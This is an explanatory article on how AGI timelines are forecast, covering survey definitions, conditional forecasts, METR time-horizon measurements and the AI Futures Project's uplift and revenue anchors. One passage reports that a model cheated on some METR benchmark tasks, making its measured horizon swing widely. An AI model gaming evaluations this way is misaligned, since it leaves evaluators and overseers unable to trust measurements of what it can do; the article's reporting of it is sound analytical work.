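# Forecasting when AI agents will reach general capability: how AGI predictions are made and how to judge them

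## What an AGI forecast predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and amateurs have predicted that it will arrive anywhere from next year to well into the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. A good deal of it arises because forecasters have different events in mind and reduce their uncertainty to a single year in different ways. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose forecasts get a lot of press, has mostly given up on the term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps "AGI" as a loose label for a set of milestones and forecasts each one separately.

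Most current forecasts concern AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, software or a robot body. Once a user sets the goal, the agent takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until the job is done. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the coming years, pictured the first consumer agents as personal assistants that a user could tell to order a burrito, or to open a budget spreadsheet and add up the month's expenses. It compared specialised coding agents to employees, with the agents taking instructions over a workplace chat program and making large changes to code on their own. The work in an occupation is mostly like this, long and only loosely specified, so forecasters care more about agents than about systems that answer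 one question at a time.

### A spread of dates

A full AGI forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the years in which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. A single date, such as "AGI in 2030", leaves out most of that information. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 9% to 2029, 7% to 2030, 6% to 2031 and 5% to 2032, and spread the remaining 46% thinly over the decades after that. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, falls in 2032, when the running total of her probabilities passes 50%. Other percentiles are found the same way. Her 10th falls within 2027, and her 90th might fall late in the century.

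So the same person can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, with a 15% chance, and that it will probably not arrive before 2032.

The mode, or most likely date, comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as AGI forecasts nearly always do. One reason for the tail is that AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive any number of years from now. Another is that spending on chips, energy and researchers has been growing too fast to continue forever, and if AGI does not arrive before that growth slows, the wait could be long. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a lopsided forecast for the full automation of coding at an AI company. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. His model had produced a median of late 2030, which he moved about a year and a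 half later, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors in the model and shortages of training data.

*AI 2027* is the best-known case of readers confusing a forecast's mode with its median. Many took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives those medians. When the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, a delay of two or three years for Kokotajlo. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, instead compared the old mode with the date that the group's model gives when every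 input is at its median. They also attributed to Kokotajlo a result that came from Lifland's inputs. Comparing an old mode with a new median exaggerates any delay, because the old mode was already earlier than the old median.

A scenario written step by step tends to reach AGI too early, even if each step is plausible. For example, AGI might require ten independent stages, each of which most likely takes three months but takes five on average, because occasionally one takes much longer. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step would reach AGI in thirty months. But the total averages fifty months, and its most likely value is also close to fifty, because the occasional delays add up over ten stages. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, but they also judged 2027 to be the most likely year for the whole sequence, so this objection does not refute it.

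A single forecaster's range of dates can be very wide. In late January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for artificial superintelligence was 2027 and his 90th was 2195. Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Both forecasters are among the people most closely associated with short timelines, yet each left a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would take until the second half of the next century or longer. Their more recent forecasts, discussed below, put far more weight on the next year or two.

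A range of dates can also describe a crowd's forecasts. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had 1,499 forecasters on its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) in February 2025. The middle half of their pooled distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038, with a median of April 2030 and 1.7% of the probability on dates after 2199. Another kind of range shows how far apart individual forecasters' medians lie. It can be narrow even when everyone is very unsure, as when fifty people each say "2035, give or take thirty years", so readers need to know which kind a source is reporting before they treat a narrow range as a sign of confidence.

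A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance should occur. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but AGI under any one definition arrives at most once. If she gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, its absence in 2031 would not prove her wrong, and its arrival in 2029 would do little to show she was right.

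### What would have to happen

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked in October 2023 about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, exists when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so if machines could do all plumbing better and for less money, plumbing would count even if no plumber had been replaced.

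The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the panel's AGI target as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist. Respondents were therefore forecasting a future vote, which could lag behind the technology if the panel is hard to convince. A footnote to the same post instead describes the target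 as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

The AI Futures Project defines its first milestones by what an AI can do inside an AI company. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, an AI meets this milestone if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with it, give it 5% of the company's computing power, and work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher takes over the rest of the research as well. This also requires what the group calls research taste, a sense for which experiments to run and what to learn from them, and for this the AI gets 1% of the computing power. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,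 2026) says more plainly that a company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the group's first milestone that covers work outside the AI company. Such an AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, and this is what Kokotajlo and Lifland now mean when they give a date for "AGI". In the group's exact test, the system is imagined in today's world with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them at once with half of the country's AI computing power. Lifland and colleagues have also described it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which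 is less precise and seems broader, since plenty of white-collar work happens in person.

Metaculus instead uses a list of tests. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a betting site, a single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation by text, image and sound in which judges try to identify it as a machine. It must also show high competence across diverse fields and control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people. Longterm Wiki reproduces the robot condition, with one successful demonstration being enough. These definite criteria are useful for a question that may stay open for decades, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that a system is general. A developer could train a system to assemble the Ferrari kit that couldn't assemble a flat-pack wardrobe.

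| Target | Physical work | Cost | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Counts, all of it | Must be cheaper than human workers | Does not count |
| Full automation of labour | Counts, all of it | Must be cheaper than human workers | Does not count |
| LEAP's AGI | Does not count | At most five times human labour | Must be on sale, but nobody has to use it |
| Automated Coder | Does not count | Capped at 5% of the company's computing power | Does not count |
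| Superhuman AI Researcher | Does not count | Capped at a further 1% | Does not count |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Does not count | Half of US AI computing power must cover any tenth of the remote jobs | Does not count |
| Metaculus's AGI | One robot assembly | No limit | Needs a public announcement only |

As the right-hand column shows, each of these forecasts concerns what a machine could do, not whether machines have replaced workers. Any of the forecast dates could therefore prove exactly right in a year when employment statistics look ordinary.

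Comparing the third and sixth rows helps to separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about how AI will develop. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier than in January, to roughly 2029 and 2033 respectively. That same spring, the median LEAP expert's date for AGI was 2050. The LEAP target requires less skill, since beating nine professionals in ten is easier than matching the best. But the word "every", the price limit, the need for a system on the open market and the vote all make it harder to meet. It is hard to explain a gap of some twenty years by those conditions, so most of it must be a disagreement about how AI will develop.

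The choice of milestone also affects a single forecaster's dates, though less. In April 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, about three years before his date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Kokotajlo's dates for the two were only about a year apart.

### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey provides the clearest evidence that forecast dates depend on how the question is worded. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and in every occupation by 2116. The 10% dates were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

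The respondents put 69 years between HLMI and full automation, which is odd because an occupation seems to be made of tasks. A surgeon examines scans, talks to patients, cuts, stitches and writes notes. If machines can do every one of these better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what part of the job the surgeon would still do better. Full automation should therefore arrive with HLMI or very shortly after it. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 one, so it was not a fluke of one year's sample.

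Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the median forecast is 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for full automation. They point to two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would go on "without major negative disruption". Someone who worries about a great war or a collapse of research funding would ignore that risk when answering about HLMI but give a later date for full automation because of it. This must explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the typical respondent thought such a disaster quite likely.

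The two questions also differed in what preceded them. Respondents to the question on full automation first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. When they were then asked about all occupations, they had already considered one that was hard to automate, and the date for "all" can be no earlier than the date for the hardest. Respondents to the HLMI question got no such prompt, and many may have pictured a typical task when the question said "every task". This seems the more promising explanation, though nobody has tested it on its own.

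The two answers may also differ because the word "occupation" made respondents think of licences, liability and customers who want a person to blame, although respondents were instructed to ignore all of these. Or respondents may think of tasks as separate pieces, and see fitting them together (noticing that the patient's story does not match the scan, deciding what to do first) as part of the job but not as a task. In that case, the two answers could be consistent. However, the definition covers every task, which surely includes deciding what to do first.

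A single pool of respondents produced two dates, 2047 and 2116, for what looks like nearly the same event, so anyone who quotes just one as what AI researchers expect is leaving out the other. Other details of phrasing also matter. The median date for HLMI was twice as far in the future when respondents were given years and asked for probabilities as when they were given probabilities and asked for years. The survey is good evidence that in 2023 researchers took early dates seriously and were very unsure, but it can't support an argument that depends on a particular decade.

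### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many AGI dates hold only if something else is true, and the condition tends to fall away when people repeat them.

The LEAP survey's dates for AGI are conditional on it arriving this century. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 50% chance by that year must be multiplied by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens about midway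 between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers that may have come from different people, but a shift of about seven years is roughly right.

The other common condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A forecast of what will happen has to allow for laws, treaties, voluntary pauses, court orders and public revolt, while a forecast made under this condition is about technology alone. For some time the AI Futures Project did not make clear which kind it was offering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supporting documents had implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some of them were assuming none. Since then they have forecast for a world in which AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they consider more informative than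 guessing how much slowing there will be. A difference between a date they gave before August and one they gave after may therefore partly reflect this change in what they were forecasting.

In their latest forecast, from November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely such a slowdown is and what the chance would be if it happened. Suppose she takes 50% as the chance without a slowdown, thinks a slowdown 30% likely, and believes it would cut the chance to 10%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. If she accepted the same technical claims but thought government intervention made a slowdown 75% likely, it would be 20%.

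The conditions also differ in which events they cover. A stock market crash that cut off funding for AI companies would not be a deliberate slowdown, so it would count against the November forecast if it delayed the predicted milestone past 2027. Whether it would breach the August condition depends on whether "technically feasible" includes having the money. A war that shut down chip factories would very likely void the HLMI forecast, which has a clause about disruption, but not the forecast for full automation of labour, which has no such clause. The Metaculus question has no clause about slowdowns, so its users have to account for whatever they think governments and companies will do. In October 2025, their estimate on the question's page (Barnett 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*) was October 2033.

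A conditional forecast is also harder to score. If governments or companies do slow AI down substantially in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the November forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because it assumed no such slowdown. Lifland and colleagues would welcome that outcome. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

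## How a capability trend is turned into a date

Many AGI dates, including the AI Futures Project's, start from a trend. The forecaster chooses a measure of what AI can do, estimates how fast it has been growing, decides what value would amount to the milestone, and calculates when the measure will get there. If the measure doubles at regular intervals, which is what exponential growth means, the calculation takes one line:

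months to go = log₂(threshold ÷ current value) × doubling time in months

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A measure that stands at 10 and has to reach 80 must double three times, which takes a year if each doubling takes four months. Forecasters disagree about what to measure, how fast it is growing, whether it will keep doubling at the same pace, and where to set the threshold.

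### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. Length is how long the task takes a human expert. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, as many people assume.

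METR first times how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. Typical tasks are to write a working function or train a classifier, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. About four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. METR couldn't do this for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

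METR then gives an AI agent the same instructions and runs it six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. From the successes and failures, METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a human t minutes:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals zero.

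When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out, for example, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. GPT-5 should succeed about 36% of the time on a task of four and a half hours, which is twice its 50% horizon, and should still fail about one time in sixteen on a five-minute task. If the curve held that far out, its 99% horizon would be only half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

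A success rate of 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of completing any particular task may be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at four minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. METR published its latest measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks added to the suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting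 that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Estimates of the longest horizons are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, horizons would take nearly fifteen months to grow from the low end to the high end. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the imprecision to a shortage of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

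Cheating made the time horizon even harder to measure when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these estimates. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

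Adding longer tasks eases the shortage, but when METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its suite in January, it acknowledged that a new set of tasks slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. A trend line that spans several suites therefore combines measurements of somewhat different things. METR can also judge a model without estimating a horizon. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) called that model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and one task that involved training a small language model quickly.

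### From a working day to a working year

In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when it will reach eight hours, a working day. Eight hours is 2.58 times as long, so the horizon has to double 1.37 times (the base-2 logarithm of 2.58). That takes 5.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 9.6 months if it doubles every seven, which was METR's original estimate for the years from 2019. Counting from April, the horizon should reach eight hours around the start of October 2026 at the faster rate, or early in February 2027 at the slower one.

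The November measurement, a 50% horizon of about a working week (40 hours), allows a rough check. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and if the same ratio holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon is a little over seven hours. Starting from 3.1 hours in April, a four-month doubling time would have given almost 11 hours by November, and a seven-month one a little over six. The seven-hour estimate implies a doubling about every six months. The check is weak, though, because the suite has changed and the ratio is a guess. A ratio of four would give ten hours, close to the figure for four-month doubling, and a ratio of eight would give five, which is below both figures.

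Most errors in the measured horizons have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months at the four-month rate. Counting the attempts on which people failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. This bias would be more serious, because it would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong.

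An agent that can do a day's work four times in five is still far from an Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers, so forecasters have to decide what horizon would be enough. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his median for the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If a year means 2,000 working hours, the horizon has to double 9.3 times from 3.1 hours. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until May 2029. At seven months per doubling, it takes 65 months, until September 2031. A threshold of three years would add 6 months to the first date and 11 to the second.

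No measurement supports either threshold. By August the group called this a huge weakness of the method and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The right threshold might be much lower, since companies split large projects into small pieces and might need only an agent that handles each piece. But someone has to split the project and notice when the pieces don't fit, and an agent with a one-year horizon on tidy tasks might still do this badly. The company could also need a success rate much higher than 80%.

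### Whether the doublings speed up

In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, almost a year earlier than the May 2029 date that the simple calculation gives with his threshold and doubling time. The difference arises mainly because his model lets the doubling time shorten as AI improves, which forecasters call superexponential growth.

The doublings do seem to have sped up. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (ryan_greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This sequence could come from a superexponential curve or from a single change of pace around 2024, when companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.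 The forum post *METR Time Horizons* favoured the second explanation. It put growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. The 3.6-month figure from November shows no sign of that slowdown, although the rough check above does not rule it out.

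For long extrapolations, the choice of curve matters more than anything else. The table below starts from 3.1 hours in April 2026, and the first doubling takes four months. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| 80% horizon to reach | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 37 | 25 |
| Three working years | 44 | 27 |
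| One working year, starting from 3.1 minutes | 61 | 32 |
| Infinite | Never | 40 |

The right-hand column has a ceiling because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on). Under this curve, the date depends little on the threshold or on how capable AI is now. If today's best agents had a horizon sixty times shorter, the date would be only seven months later.

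The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection to the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in a June 2025 post, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. That model gave a lot of weight to a curve with the same 10% shrinkage. titotal argued that the authors had neither fitted the curve to past data nor derived it from a worked-out theory, although it largely determined their answer. titotal also reported that a graph the authors had circulated did not match the curve in their code. A second method in the model was supposed to start with a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the code ignored the fit and used the forecasters' own guess. titotal also drew several quite different curves through METR's points, all of which fitted tolerably well and led to very different futures.

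Lifland, replying for his co-authors, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but he defended superexponential growth. He argued that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. A person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks involves learning to plan, test and recover from mistakes. Lifland and his colleagues also argue that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so the curve would have to steepen before such an AI could arrive. They defended publishing models this uncertain on the grounds that people have to plan on some expectation of the future, and an explicit model at least lets critics find its mistakes.

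The argument from an infinite horizon is sound, but it doesn't establish when the steepening begins or how strong it is. A curve that stays exponential until 2035 and then bends upwards is equally consistent with it. METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which is one kind of superexponential curve. titotal was therefore right that the data available at the time gave little support to the model's superexponential curve. Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder was December 2028, but he had published 2030 as his own. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

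Later results have counted somewhat against both sides. When GPT-5 appeared with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours at the end of 2025, and could not see any model closing the gap that year. The line was too high, since the best horizon was still only 3.1 hours the following spring. But the horizon rose from 25 minutes to 3.1 hours in about eight months, doubling in less than three months on average. METR changed its suite in between, so the comparison is loose. The line was several months early, which is a small error for an AGI forecast.

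Another problem with fitting any smooth curve is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs to estimate how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about two and thirty minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if the relationship has one flat stretch, it could have other flat stretches, or steep ones, among tasks that take several months, and METR has no tasks that long to test this.

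### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

These problems led the AI Futures Project to look for other measures. Its model projects the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. The model also estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the forecast date is when the projection reaches that amount. Until August 2026 the group set this requirement using time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a company's software engineers. The group calls these three measures anchors. Each author gives them weights, and the model combines the results.

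The revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. Its August estimates were 161 for the current score and 15 points a year for the growth rate. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have just after it built an Automated Coder.

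Suppose the threshold is thirty times today's revenue. If revenue grows tenfold a year, the company reaches it in about 18 months. The authors expect growth to slow, and their median estimates of the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold, reaching the threshold would take about 23 months.

Revenue is an attractive measure because accountants record it and customers pay only for what they find useful. But it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of for research. No one knows how much money an Automated Coder would bring in, either. A company might keep its best coding AI for its own use, and revenue would then lag behind capability.

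The authors give most weight to uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. The simple version of their method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the gain. For example, an engineer who works twice as fast with AI has an uplift of 2x and a gain of 1.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder. The gain (uplift minus one) must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months. The table varies these inputs one at a time.

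| Uplift in August 2026 | Threshold | Doubling time of the gain | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |

The full AI Futures Model produces the threshold in the last row in its median case, though its developers expect the true value to be somewhat lower. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where nobody knows whether the threshold is a month, a year or infinity.

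The full model lets the doubling time vary. It assumes that the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly. The curve levels off above 100%, because one that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave a few important tasks that people do better. As a result, the gain grows almost exponentially while the Automated Coder is far away, and faster than exponentially as it gets close. The uplift method therefore also assumes superexponential growth, but this assumption is milder and affects the date much less.

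Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three anchors gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This agreement should probably count for little, because he guessed the inputs to all three after years of thinking about the subject, and someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will tend to find inputs that lead to that date plausible. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, but admit they may have been biased without noticing. Halstead took the model's output less literally. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

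### How much uplift there is

Nobody has a good measurement of uplift, which weakens the uplift method. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between widely differing estimates. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees estimated their own coding uplift at 4x on average. A METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for all of AI research and development, of which coding is only one part.

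The growth rate also comes from the Anthropic surveys. Employees reported 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, so the gain over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors thought this was unrepresentative because Claude Mythos Preview, new at the time of the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term ECI trend. They calculated when the trend would have reached the model's score, which lengthened the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth.

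People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and employees of an AI company have reasons to overstate it. A constant exaggeration would do little harm. If employees always report twice the true gain, the growth rate is unaffected, and a forecaster who starts from their figure is one doubling too far ahead and predicts a date five months too early. Exaggeration that grows over time is worse. Suppose employees were accurate in the first survey but reported a 4x speedup in the second, when the true speedup was 2.5x. The true gain would then have risen only sixfold, and the doubling time, after the same correction for Mythos Preview, would be nearly five months instead of 3.5.

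In November Lifland and colleagues extended self-reported uplift for research labour in general and got mid-2028 for the later milestone of a Superhuman AI Researcher, though they warned that the self-reports might be too optimistic. They also extended the relationship between ECI and the speed-up of AI software research. This gave December 2027 if the self-reports were accurate, and July 2027 if AI had contributed nothing a year earlier and the whole speed-up was recent. Assuming a smaller speed-up in the past makes the forecast earlier because the trend must then be steeper to reach the same present level, and only a lower estimate of the recent speed-up would make it later.

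An experiment would measure how much AI speeds up work better than a survey would. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Random assignment prevents enthusiasts from choosing the better tool, and nobody has to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken.

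But the pilot compares one AI with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster either makes a person than working without AI. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.5x on this task, Fable 5 would have given 2.7x, and the gain would have risen from 0.5 to 1.7, or nearly two doublings. The pilot also covers only one task, with a score that a computer can check, and current agents are strongest at that kind of work. A series of such trials across ordinary engineering work would improve the uplift method more than any refinement of the curve.

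### Benchmark tasks and office work

METR measures time horizons on tasks that are tidier than most jobs. It gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, so an employee who knows the project could do the same work in much less time. The tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

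The first two of these would not necessarily spoil a forecast. If employees are always five times faster than METR's contractors, every horizon is five times too long, and a forecaster can correct for this by moving the threshold. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, found that one curve fitted a different benchmark well, but language models estimated the human times, so it is weaker evidence.

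The third reason, which is harder to correct for, is that companies train agents by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and other skills may not improve at the same rate. The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

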